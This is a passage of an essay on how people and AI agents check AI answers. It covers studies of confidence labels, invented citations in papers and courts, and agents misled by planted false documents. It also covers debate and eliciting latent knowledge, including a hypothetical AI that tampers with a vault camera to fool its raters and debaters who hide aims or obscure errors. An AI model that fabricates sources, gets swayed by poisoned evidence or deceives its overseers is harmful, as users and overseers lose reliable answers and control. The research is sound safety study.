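Developers could instead tell users when an answer needs checking. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Some answers were wrong, including one that gave the starting dose of labetalol, a blood pressure medicine, as 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Depending on the group, the answer came with a label such as "high confidence" or "low confidence", a percentage, icons showing sources, or nothing.

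People who saw some indication of confidence gave correct answers an average accuracy rating of 3.77 out of 5 and wrong answers 3.62. They also gave answers marked as high confidence an average of 3.77 and those marked as low confidence 3.62. The researchers had assigned the confidence levels without regard to whether the answers were correct, so an uninformative label changed ratings about as much as actual correctness did. When participants then learned whether the answer was correct, the type of label no longer made a measurable difference to their trust.

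Despite these results, a confidence label that usually matched the truth would still tend to push people toward the right judgment. But people disagree about what such labels mean. In interviews, some took confidence to be the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it meant how closely the answer followed its source. One person thought a very confident chatbot had already double-checked its answer and saw no need to check it again, so a label meant to tell people when to check could discourage them from checking.

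The participants in this experiment had only a screenshot, so they couldn't open the sources. The experiment tested how people react to the appearance of sources, while the January experiment by Warren and colleagues tested what people do when they can read them. This difference probably explains much of why the evidence seemed so important in January and the source icons had so little effect in October.

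### What the cited pages contain

People who do open the links will often find that the page doesn't support the claim. In March and April 2026, Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 popular searches to test Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. They broke the summaries into 98,020 small factual claims and compared each with the pages cited. The pages failed to support 11% of the claims. They contradicted 4.1%, and the text that the researchers could retrieve did not mention the other 7%.

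Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, found much worse results for health. In September 2026 they put 3,611 health questions to Google, and an overview appeared for 96% of them. They estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that had citations. Of all the statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages contained that advice.

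The health questions were long and often complicated, which may have made them harder to answer from a few web pages. The two teams also used different units. A statement can contain several small claims, and one unsupported detail may make the whole statement count as unsupported. If each small claim has an 89% chance of being supported, and the failures are independent, a statement containing five of them has a 56% chance of being fully supported. This comparison is rough because real statements vary in length, but it shows that the two results may be closer than they look. Agnoli and colleagues used software to judge support. It was stricter than the human coders who checked a sample of its work, and the 56.7% already includes a correction for this.

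Agnoli and colleagues compared medical overviews with criteria written by doctors and found that those whose statements were better supported by the cited pages were not more accurate. This may be because a statement can be true even if the cited page doesn't contain it, or can match the page and still be out of date or leave out an important warning. Errors in the automated scoring could also have hidden a weak relationship between support and accuracy. Even so, a user who checked every citation in these overviews might have learned little about which ones gave good medical advice.

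Some users had no sources to open, because Overviews cited nothing for 17.6% of the questions that Agnoli and colleagues classed as high risk, compared with 6.4% of the low-risk ones. The person with the two medicines could treat an answer without sources as a reason to call a pharmacist.

### Editors and moderators

Several people could look up the references in a scientific paper, including its authors, reviewers and editor. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, investigated how many invented references get past all of them. They collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and in PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles.

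The researchers searched for each title in two large databases. They then used an AI model to remove references to non-academic works and to repair titles that their software had copied badly, and searched for the remaining titles in Google Scholar. A title they couldn't find might have been invented, but it might also have belonged to an obscure book or contained a serious typing error, so they didn't try to decide whether any particular reference was fake. The share of missing titles had been stable until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so they treated that earlier share as the normal level of error and counted only the increase above it as invented references.

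By August 2025, an estimated 0.21% of references on bioRxiv were invented, compared with 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. Zhao and colleagues projected the trend to the end of the year and estimated a total of 146,932 invented references for 2025 across the four collections.

The method assumes that nothing else made titles harder to find after 2022. Invented references were more common in fields and papers whose writing showed more signs of AI use, which supports this assumption. The estimate may be too low, because Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, even when the work itself was missing. An invented reference that several authors had copied would have passed this test.

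Most of the increase came from papers with a few invented references among many real ones. The fakes are hard to notice because an editor who looks up three references will usually find three real papers.

Moderators at arXiv reject some submissions before they appear. Invented references were about 4.5 times as common in rejected papers as in accepted ones, but Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of all invented references still got through. The moderators aren't supposed to check reference lists, so they probably kept out the rest because careless papers had other faults too.

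Peer review seems to have caught an even smaller share. The researchers compared 2,241 bioRxiv papers that had untraceable references with the versions journals later published, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there. This figure covers only accepted papers, so it doesn't reflect any rejections over fake references. The most prestigious tenth of biomedical journals had markedly fewer invented references and the least prestigious tenth had more, but there was no clear pattern in between.

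An invented reference becomes harder to expose once a published paper cites it. Google Scholar creates entries for works that it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries that lead to no real publication. A person who searches there for one of the assistant's three papers may therefore find a listing even if the paper doesn't exist. It is safer to look for the paper itself on the journal's website, or at least for an abstract.

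### Courts and paying clients

Courts have an advantage over journals, because each side's lawyers gain by discovering that the other side's cases are invented. The best-known example came to light this way. In 2023 a man was suing the airline Avianca in New York, and the airline's lawyers could not find several of the decisions his lawyers had cited. ChatGPT had made them up. One of the man's lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had said yes, but it would probably have said yes either way. The judge fined two of the man's lawyers and their firm $5,000.

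People kept submitting invented citations to courts despite the publicity. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by an AI system. By November 2025 it listed more than 500 cases worldwide and was growing by several a day, so the total must now be much higher. Many involved people representing themselves, but well-resourced lawyers have made the same mistake. In April 2026 The New York Times reported that the leading law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had blamed AI hallucinations for errors in a court filing.

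The database includes only cases in which somebody noticed the fabrication, and nobody knows how many invented decisions have gone unnoticed. An invented decision is more likely to go unnoticed when the other side has no lawyer, or when it supports a minor point that nobody disputes.

Clients who pay for a report may have no opponent to check it for them. In 2025 the Australian government published a report on its welfare system that the consultancy Deloitte had written for about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a book he had never heard of by a law professor whose work he knew. The report also cited other works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that its staff had used an AI model, and it agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. The company maintained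 that the report's findings and recommendations were unaffected.

The government missed all of this before publication, but the report was public, and one knowledgeable reader spotted the problem. If each reader has a 1% chance of looking up a particular reference, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 readers will do so. The others benefit only if that reader reports the problem and somebody corrects it, as happened here. An AI assistant's answer to a private question has only one reader, so at the same rate there is a 99% chance that nobody will look up the reference.

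Many AI-written reports are closer to the private answer than to the Deloitte report. A company may never publish the report with 40 citations, and colleagues who receive it may assume the overseer has checked the citations. If the overseer also assumes someone else has, perhaps because the developer advertises the AI system's accuracy, an invented reference can pass through the whole company without anyone trying to look it up.

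## AI systems that investigate on a person's behalf

An AI agent can open every link in a report and keep searching long after most people would give up. The overseer could have an agent read all 40 citations, and the person with the two medicines could ask a second assistant to investigate the first one's answer. But the agent also relies on other people's reports, and a paper fabricated to fool human readers may fool it too. Delegation also doesn't end the regress, because the user has to trust the agent to choose what to read and to describe it correctly.

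### Trusting the agent's selection

Delegating to an AI system often works for straightforward questions. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that four leading models answered questions about recent news with 88 to 96% accuracy. But when the questions contained false details, Grok 4's accuracy was 70% and GPT-5's was only 19%, barely better than guessing among the six options. A person who misremembers what a doctor said could easily ask such a question.

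An agent can also mislead by leaving relevant studies unread. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, point out that an early paper supporting a claim can lead an agent to search for similar papers and stop before it reaches any that contradict it. They had two models search the studies behind 200 medical review questions, with the studies that favoured one answer listed first in some runs and last in others. The available studies were the same in both orders, but the average direction of the evidence the models read differed by about 0.24 on a scale from −1 to 1.

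Xiao and colleagues devised a correction that predicts what the unread studies found and adjusts for how likely the agent was to choose each study it read. The correction reduced the difference by 39%. But it requires a list of all available documents and a record of how likely the agent was to choose each one, which someone using a commercial research agent is unlikely to have.

An ideal test of these agents would trace each claim to its citation, then to the passage that supports it, and check whether the source is reliable. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found that no current benchmark covers all these steps. Several recent studies test the last step by adding false documents to the material an agent can search.

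### One false summary among true records

*DRNoise* (July 2026) tests agents on 100 questions that they can answer only by combining records. One question asks which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No single document names the right supplier, Brindle Components. The agent has to match supplier codes to names, check when certificates expire, and compare scheduled and actual arrival times. A second chain of records, including payment accounts and delivery times at the gate, leads to the same answer.

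The researchers ran each question with and without one extra document. For the supplier question, the extra document was a short trade-publication review that named a different company, Orison Fabrication, as meeting both conditions. All the true records remained available.

| Model | Correct without the false summary | Correct with it | Correct answers that changed to the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
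| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

Qwen3-32B lost the least accuracy only because it could answer few of the questions to begin with. The problem also appeared in a different agent program using GPT-5.4, whose accuracy fell from 70% to 22%.

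With the false summary present, GPT-5.4 still found at least one true record for every question. But it made an average of 4.5 searches instead of 7.1, and it retrieved a complete chain of records for only 16 questions instead of 45. The researchers call this *verification inertia*, the tendency to accept a convenient answer without properly checking it against the underlying records.

Accepting a summary is often reasonable, because most published summaries are probably accurate. If only one question in a hundred came with a false summary like these, GPT-5.4's overall accuracy would fall from 81.7% to about 81.0%. But forgers choose which questions to target, and they have the most reason to choose those where a wrong answer would benefit them. An agent that has already read a record contradicting the summary also has a specific reason to doubt it, so it is no longer justified in trusting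 the summary by default.

When the false claim appeared in an ordinary trade review, GPT-5.4 changed 84% of its correct answers to match it. The share fell to 54% when the claim appeared in an anonymous forum post, and was about the same (83%) when it appeared in an official audit report.

### Finding a refutation and using it

An agent may give a false answer because it never found the evidence against it, or because it found that evidence and did not use it. *DRNoise* separates these possibilities with a formula:

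d = (1 − r)δ₀ + rδ₁

Here *d* is the probability that the agent gives the false answer, and *r* is the probability that it finds records ruling that answer out before it stops searching. The agent gives the false answer with probability δ₁ if it finds those records and δ₀ if it doesn't.

Suppose an agent finds a refutation 30% of the time. It gives the false answer 95% of the time when it doesn't find one and 30% of the time when it does, so it gives the false answer about 76% of the time overall. If it always found the refutation, that figure would fall to 30%. If it found refutations no more often but never gave the false answer after finding one, the figure would be about 67%.

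Three of GPT-5.4's investigations illustrate both faults. In one, it looked for a code name, stopped after two searches and repeated the summary's answer, although nothing it had read settled the question. In another, it said a branch had working battery storage after reading a record that the battery was under maintenance. In the third, it named Rook Machining as the supplier whose deliveries were all on time, although its results had twice included a record of a Rook shipment that was due at 11:30 and arrived at 12:06. The researchers selected these cases as examples, so the cases do not show how common each fault is.

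Much of the difficulty seems to come from having to search. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 all the relevant records at once, it answered all 100 questions correctly without the false summary and 91 with it. Accuracy also rose from 12% to 63% when they replaced one chain of records with a report that stated the true answer directly.

An agent that always rejects a false answer once it finds a refutation can still make many errors if it stops searching early. For example, if finding the refutation would take five more searches and the agent has a 20% chance of stopping before each one, it will accept the false answer 67% of the time. A larger search budget would not help, because the agent would stop before using it.

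The researchers also tried adding instructions to GPT-5.4's prompt.

| Instruction | Correct answers out of 100, with the false summary present |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| Verify the answer against the evidence and keep searching | 28 |
| Check answers stated in summaries against the underlying records | 67 |
| Cite at least two independent records that support the answer | 64 |

The last two instructions warned the agent about summaries, and the false document was a summary. A user will seldom know in advance what form a fabrication will take. Preferring records to summaries also works only if the records are genuine, and Scott Reuben invented the patient data itself.

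### Invented worlds and a comparison with people

An agent may have learned an answer in training, which makes it harder to measure how well it judges sources. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, avoided this problem by using AI to create four small imitation internets about invented laws, companies and events. Together these contained 15,476 articles on 77 websites. They also removed questions that GPT-5 could usually answer without searching, which left 587 questions.

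They then ran each question with and without a false article at the top of the first search results. For example, several websites correctly reported that the maximum penalty under an invented law was $2.5 million, while the false article gave $8.7 million and cited a review that did not exist. The false article reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%, and that of OpenAI's older o3 model from 48.4% to 16.7%. GPT-5 used its search and reading tools about as often with the false article as without it. The agents remained highly confident in their wrong answers, even though their instructions were to be sceptical and compare sources.

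People using the same search tool answered 98% of questions correctly without the false article and 93% with it. They had only 50 questions, all from one of the worlds, because Shah and Ozgur wanted to confirm that the questions were answerable, not to compare people broadly with AI systems. The 93% figure cannot come from one right-or-wrong answer to each question, since 93% of 50 is 46.5, but it could if two people had answered each question.

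Even if the figure is a few points out, these people coped far better than the agents, but they had some advantages. They saw each question both with and without the false article, so some may have remembered what they had read the first time. They also knew that the world was invented and that plausible articles might be false. Most importantly, several accurate articles contradicted each false one. People looking up fresh news in Aslett and colleagues' experiments often had no such help. The result shows that careful people could outperform 2025 models when good evidence was available, but someone checking a claim in a hurry is not usually in that position.

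Shah and Ozgur suspect that the agents gave too much weight to the first search result, but could not test this because they always put the false article first.

### Authority matters more than rank

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, varied the position of false documents. Their July study used 100 research tasks and two open-source research agents, each running on three models. For each task, they chose a false conclusion, added documents that supported it, and counted how many final reports endorsed it. None did without the added documents, but 54.7% did when there was just one. Adding more made little difference, as the average was 61.0% with three documents and 58.3% with five.

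| What the researchers varied | Share of reports that endorsed the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| Search rank | 66.2% near the top, 64.5% near the bottom |
| Authority of the named institution | 61.0% high, 46.2% low |
| Style | 61.0% research paper, 37.5% social media post |
| When the document appeared | 40.5% before the research, 85.5% just before the agent wrote its report |

Moving a document down the search results barely affected its influence, but lowering the authority of its apparent source reduced endorsement by about 15 percentage points. The effect was larger for Google's Gemini Deep Research, where endorsement fell from 54% to 8%. However, the researchers could not alter that product's web search, so they supplied the documents as local files, which an agent may treat differently from pages it finds online.

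Human readers also give more weight to respected institutions, usually with good reason. But the agents were responding to an institution's name on a document, and anyone can put a name on a document. A lateral reader would look for the document on the institution's own website.

The models could identify these documents as false when asked about them directly. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with web search had all judged misleading, and three of those five also powered the research agents. A model can therefore reject a document when checking it separately and still rely on it during a long research task. An overseer may do better to ask about each important source separately than to ask whether a finished report is sound.

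The researchers also tried two defences on one of the agents. Without either, 60 to 76% of reports endorsed the false conclusion, depending on the model. Telling the agent to treat information as unverified until corroborated reduced this to 37 to 57%. Having a second agent check the finished report claim by claim reduced it to 20 to 58%. With both defences it was 15 to 62%, and the model at 62% did slightly better with either defence alone.

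The second agent was not an independent check because it ran on the same model as the first and searched the same documents. It could find the misleading ones again and accept them as confirmation. Using another company's model might help, but different models often make the same mistakes, and the second agent would still need sources the forger had not tampered with.

People have already exploited this weakness outside the laboratory. In March 2026 a televised consumer investigation placed false information online about a nonexistent fitness tracker, the Apollo-9, and several chatbots then recommended it. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the case in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* and test ten agents on shopping questions involving invented brands. The agents became worse at recognising false evidence when it appeared to have independent support.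 Prompts urging caution made them check more often, but agents that had already accepted a false claim seldom rejected it later. In terms of the formula, the prompts seem to have raised *r* without lowering δ₁ enough.

An agent can give a wrong answer even when none of its sources are fabricated. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) found that agents sometimes give the answer to a similar question instead of the one they were asked. For example, an agent might use an accurate leaflet about a slow-release tablet to answer a question about the ordinary version. Prompting agents to check that the evidence matched the question reduced this error but did not eliminate it.

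These results may not apply to the latest models. *DRNoise*, Shah and Ozgur, and Zhu and colleagues did not test GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4, and there appear to be no published results for those models on the same tests. More capable models are not always better at resisting false sources. GPT-5.4 and MiMo v2.5 were almost equally accurate without the false summary, but GPT-5.4 resisted it much more often. In Zhu and colleagues' study, the most capable of the three models was the most easily misled in one of the two agents.

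### When a system doubts too much

Making agents more suspicious risks making them reject true claims. Stricter instructions improved GPT-5.4's accuracy, but every summary in the test was false, so the test could not measure how often the model would have rejected true ones.

Google's Gemini 3 has shown excessive doubt. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes an account by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had early access to the model in November 2025. Gemini denied that the year was 2025. When Karpathy showed it articles and pictures, it accused him of faking them with AI and pointed out "dead giveaways" in genuine Wikipedia entries. He realised that he had forgotten to turn on its search tool. Once he turned it on, Gemini searched the web and accepted the date. He thought he might have been using an early version with outdated instructions.

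Users had reported a similar problem with the previous model. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one person found that the model gave the right date in Google's consumer app but not on its site for developers. Someone explained in reply that in the app the model could search for the date or get it from another tool.

A model learns from text collected before a certain date, but people use it for months or years afterwards, so it can learn about later events only from what it receives during use. With search turned off, everything Gemini knew about November 2025 came from Karpathy and its instructions. Gemini could not use his articles to determine whether he was deceiving it, because he could have faked them and it had no other source to check them against.

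Gemini was therefore not absurd to be suspicious, but it handled the evidence badly. Finding "giveaways" was no evidence of forgery if Gemini would have found them in any picture from 2025, genuine or fake. Titelbaum's objection to inquiries that cannot fail applies here. Gemini also had a good reason to accept the date without searching, because people normally use a model some time after its training data ends.

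Search helped because the results came from Google and would have been much harder for Karpathy to fake. But search results also reach the model as text, and it can't directly see who produced that text. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a user who read Gemini 3's reasoning in February 2026 reports that it called its search results "almost certainly simulated". The model still reached a reasonable answer nearly every time, but spent much of its effort treating real events as a hypothetical scenario.

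The operator of such a system could in principle control all its inputs, including those from any camera or clock added to it. The operator could therefore deceive the system as completely as the global deception described earlier would, and no check can rule that out.

A user has other ways to check. Karpathy could look at a calendar, and the person with the two medicines can telephone a pharmacist.

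## What scalable oversight assumes a human judge can check

If an AI system has done an analysis that would take a person years to repeat, an overseer may find nobody else who knows enough to say whether it is right. Researchers on scalable oversight try to design the review so that the overseer has to answer only one small question, and can do so without trusting the system. Whether this escapes the regress depends on what the question is about.

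### How debate narrows a dispute

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems to argue against each other. Two systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's errors. Researchers often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single system argues for one answer and the judge questions it.

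The full case for an answer is like a tree, with each claim resting on several others. A debate follows only one path through it. Whenever Alice supports a claim with smaller claims, Bob picks the one he thinks is false, and they argue only about that one.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. In a small version of their example, Alice says there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. The judge will add small numbers and test whether one number is prime, but will not test a hundred. Alice has to split her total between two parts of the range, and Bob chooses which part to dispute.

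| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How she divides it | Part Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | 26 | 15 in 0–49, 11 in 50–99 | 50–99 |
| 50–99 | 11 | 6 in 50–74, 5 in 75–99 | 75–99 |
| 75–99 | 5 | 2 in 75–87, 3 in 88–99 | 88–99 |
| 88–99 | 3 | 2 in 88–93, 1 in 94–99 | 88–93 |
| 88–93 | 2 | 1 in 88–90, 1 in 91–93 | 91–93 |
| 91–93 | 1 | 1 in 91, 0 in 92–93 | 91 |

The judge finds that 91 is 7 × 13, so Bob wins. Alice would have lost however she divided the numbers, because a wrong total always has at least one wrong part. For a range of a billion numbers, about 30 divisions would be enough to reach a single number. In consultancy, no opponent chooses which part to examine, and a judge who chose by coin toss would reach 91 only once in 64 attempts on average.

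Irving and colleagues proved that if the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, a judge limited to quick calculations can settle any question in PSPACE. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. They treat the proof as an analogy. The practical case for debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say needs testing.

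Debate is a good reply to premise 4 of the regress argument because the judge can stop after one check. Bob's job is to look for reasons to doubt his opponent's claims, and the judge trusts by default whatever he leaves unchallenged. But Bob's silence is evidence for a claim only if he would have objected to a false one.

### Five assumptions

For the judge's last check to settle the original question, five things have to be true:

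1. The judge has access to some ground truth.
2. The evidence that the debaters quote is authentic.
3. A false claim breaks down into a step that the judge can see is false.
4. The honest debater has the same access to the evidence as the dishonest one.
5. True arguments persuade the judge more than false ones do.

The dispute about primes meets all five. The judge can multiply 7 by 13, nobody can forge the number 91, and Bob can count as well as Alice. Premise 3 is false here because the judge ends up with a reason that did not come from any other source.

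### When the last point is a report about the world

Other debates end with a factual question that calculation can't settle. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate about a large change to a program. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value. The programmer traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a step that relies on a library (a collection of ready-made code). The programmer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the version in use differs from the one documented. The judge then only has to find out which version is in use.

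A judge who can log in to the machine can check this easily, but a log file from the programmer is only more testimony. Irving and colleagues recognised this limit. They write, "Debate only works if this revealed context cannot be a lie," and give the example of a coin toss that the judge isn't shown. In their experiment, two programs argued about which digit a hidden picture contained, and could reveal real pixels but not forge them.

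Suppose Alice says the two medicines are safe together and Bob disagrees. They narrow the dispute to whether any of the 60 volunteers had a serious reaction. Alice quotes the paper, and the judge finds the sentence there. Bob could have exposed a paper that did not exist or a quotation that was not in it. He could also have produced a trial that Alice left out, which the judge would not have found by checking her citations. But if the researchers invented the volunteers, the judge can only confirm that the paper contains the sentence, which a reader could do without Alice and Bob's help.

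A debate can reach the wrong verdict even when both debaters are honest. In a 2007 debate about celecoxib and pregabalin, the judge would have confirmed what Scott Reuben's paper said, and an honest opposing debater would have had no reason to object, although the paper's data were fabricated. For papers like Reuben's, debate leaves premise 3 unchallenged.

### Two debaters with the same sources

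Irving and colleagues want the debaters to be about equally capable, because a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent can't refute. They suggest using two copies of the same model, which makes the debaters equally skilled but not independent. If both copies treat the invented disease bixonimania as real, neither will object.

The two systems may also have unequal access to evidence. A system that ran an experiment has the original records, while its opponent may have only the finished report. The opponent can ask for the records, but it can't be sure that the first system hasn't altered them. To make the opponent useful, an overseer should give it records taken directly from the machines that made them and let it search for sources that the first system did not choose.

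### Human judgement as an oracle

The original theory of debate let the debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest debater might need an impossible amount of work to answer a liar. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates that avoid this. In one version, one debater writes out every step of its work, the other names a step it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs a manageable amount of work even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements stays the same however long the written work is.

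Their proofs represent human judgement as an *oracle*, which in computing theory is a box that answers any question of a certain kind, and they take its answers as given. The oracle also stands for search results, camera and sensor readings, and the output of other programs. These are the sources that someone might have fabricated, so the theory assumes an answer to premise 3 without providing one.

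One example is a review of whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice searches for studies and leaves out any with a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects to leaving one out, Alice must state the probability that a person would call that study flawed, say 75%. People then rate the study, and she wins if close to 75% of them call it flawed. A debater therefore wins by predicting what the raters will think. For one of Reuben's articles in 2007, the winning prediction would have been that hardly anyone would find a flaw.

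The theory allows for judges who sometimes disagree. It assumes a limit, *K*, on how much their errors can affect the result. If the chance of a "yes" on each question shifts by at most one percentage point, the chance of a final "yes" shifts by less than *K* points. This protects against small errors on many questions, but not against a large error on one. If *K* is 1 or more and a forged study changes the raters' answer to one question from almost certainly "no" to almost certainly "yes", the limit allows the final answer to change just as much.

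Even with *K* at 1, the formula for a disputed judgement requires about 20 million ratings. Proofs like this one are not designed to keep such numbers low, so a practical version might need far fewer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can still work when the oracle answers some questions wrongly, either a limited number or a random selection.

### Errors that nobody can find

An honest debater can also lose when all the facts are available. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. A dishonest debater could often make an argument that both sides knew was wrong, but neither could find the mistake in it. The researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

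They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Suppose a liar claims that this number is prime. The liar picks some number X, then argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater can use a standard test to prove that RSA-2048 is not prime, so at least one of the liar's two statements must be false. But identifying which one requires knowing roughly how large the factors are, and nobody has an efficient way to find that out. The liar can reply that the honest debater's proof must also contain a mistake that is just as hard to find.

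Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work, because the two arguments look so different. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. To build one, the liar picks a related claim that would probably be true if the liar's answer were right but has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The liar argues that this claim supports the answer, then does the same with more claims. After five such claims, if they are independent, there is about a 97% chance that at least one is false. The liar doesn't know which one, so questioning the liar won't reveal it.

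These arguments contain a false step that the judge might recognise if shown it, but Bob can't lead the judge to it. If one step in 1,000 is false and the judge checks 100 at random, the chance of finding it is 10%, the same as without a debate. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds that even when an AI system's own version of an argument is short, the version a person could check may be too long for the system to produce.

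### Arguments that survive a few errors

In the debate that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, Bob does not have to find the mistake, and he wins if neither debater can find it. Alice divides her claim into parts, and Bob estimates the probability that each part is true. Alice must then choose one of his estimates and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. In the RSA example, Bob could give each of the liar's two statements a 50% chance of being true. Alice could not show that either estimate was too low without knowing more about the factors.

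They prove that Bob can produce estimates good enough to beat a dishonest Alice on average, without using much more computation than she does. But the judge will reject some true claims, because Bob can defeat a long, correct argument by giving many of its steps a slightly low probability. An honest Alice therefore needs a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. The first version of the proof defined stability wrongly. Three of its authors found the error, and a version dated July 2026 corrects it.

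*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) develops a simpler debate for the same class of problems. In its example, a social science claim counts as true if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers are correct and support the claim. If the claim is false, at most half are correct and support it, so she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. That is at least a quarter of the papers she relies on, so if Bob picks one of those at random, he has at least a one in four chance of finding one she misdescribed.

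If Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single mistake could reverse the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. Under Li and colleagues' rules, Bob can instead show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and Alice loses immediately.

The papers' claims may rest on further claims, so a debate can have several levels. With three levels and a one in four chance at each, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false claim. About 190 debates, each ending in one human judgement, would expose it with 95% probability. Checking everything would take almost a million judgements if there were 99 claims at each level. Li and colleagues also prove that no debate could work with substantially fewer human judgements if its designers can only ask people questions and can't use any knowledge of how people reach their answers.

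The one in four chance is the chance of picking a paper that Alice has described wrongly, and the judge still has to recognise that the description is wrong. If judges recognise only 30% of such papers, the chance of exposing her with one pick falls to 7.5%. The rule against sensitive arguments also excludes many ordinary questions about evidence. For example, only a few trials compare any two given medicines, so an honest answer about them may depend on a single paper.

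### Misleading with true statements

Irving and colleagues worry that people tend to judge an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, the other may be unable to change the judge's mind. Experiments can test whether true arguments win anyway. In one of them, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), about half the judges started with a mistaken belief. Debate's advantage over consultancy also seems to depend on the task. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), it has been smaller in subjects such as mathematics and coding than in tasks where the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge.

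Barnes and Christiano found a different problem, in which some dishonest debaters made only true claims that together gave a false impression. This left the honest debater with no false claim to attack. They addressed this by letting the debaters argue about which answer the claims so far really support. This works if the honest debater notices what is misleading and can explain it to the judge.

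A debater can also pursue a hidden aim while arguing for the correct verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and a debater can win by saying so while choosing evidence that suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage, a question the judge was never asked to decide. Similarly, a report could correctly conclude that two medicines are safe to take together while citing only studies favorable to one manufacturer.

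The mathematical result is narrower than this example. In the model, a debater has to report many probabilities and shifts each one slightly up or down depending on a hidden fact. Each shift is too small for the opponent to challenge successfully, but over many rounds the shifts can reveal the fact to anyone who reads the transcript. The verdict stays almost as reliable as before, so this doesn't show that debate misleads judges about the question they are deciding. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge the average shift over many rounds. Averaged over 100 rounds, a steady shift can be detected at about a tenth of the size needed in a single round.

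### The vault problem

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system can predict what a camera in the vault will show after any series of actions. People rate the predicted pictures, and the system carries out the actions that lead to pictures they like. Many of its plans are too complicated for a person to follow. One plan might stop a thief, while another might let the thief leave with the diamond but make the camera keep showing it. The raters would see the same picture and give both plans the same rating.

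In this case premise 3 is true, because everything the owner sees comes through equipment that the AI system could have altered. Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install many independent sensors, but dangerous to depend on adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it, because a capable enough system might deceive them all. Debate would not help much either. If Bob said that someone had tampered with the camera and Alice denied it, both could only point to the same picture.

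The owner of a real vault could have a jeweller test the diamond. The problem is more serious when nobody can make an equivalent check, for example when an AI system runs thousands of experiments and keeps the only records of them.

Christiano and colleagues' idea is to ask the system. If it correctly predicted what the camera would show after the tampering, it must in some sense have known about the tampering. They call the problem of getting it to report such facts *eliciting latent knowledge*. The obvious method is to add a part to the model that answers questions, called a *reporter*, and train it on cases in which people are confident of the answer. Unfortunately, two very different reporters would do equally well in that training:

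- A *direct translator* puts what the system has worked out into words that people understand.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the video, and gives that as its answer.

They give the same answers whenever people judge correctly, and different answers when the tampering is good enough to fool people. If the trainers make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces those mistakes. Asking it whether the diamond is safe is like the king's test of the jester, since it will answer "yes" whenever the picture looks right.

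### What researchers have tried since

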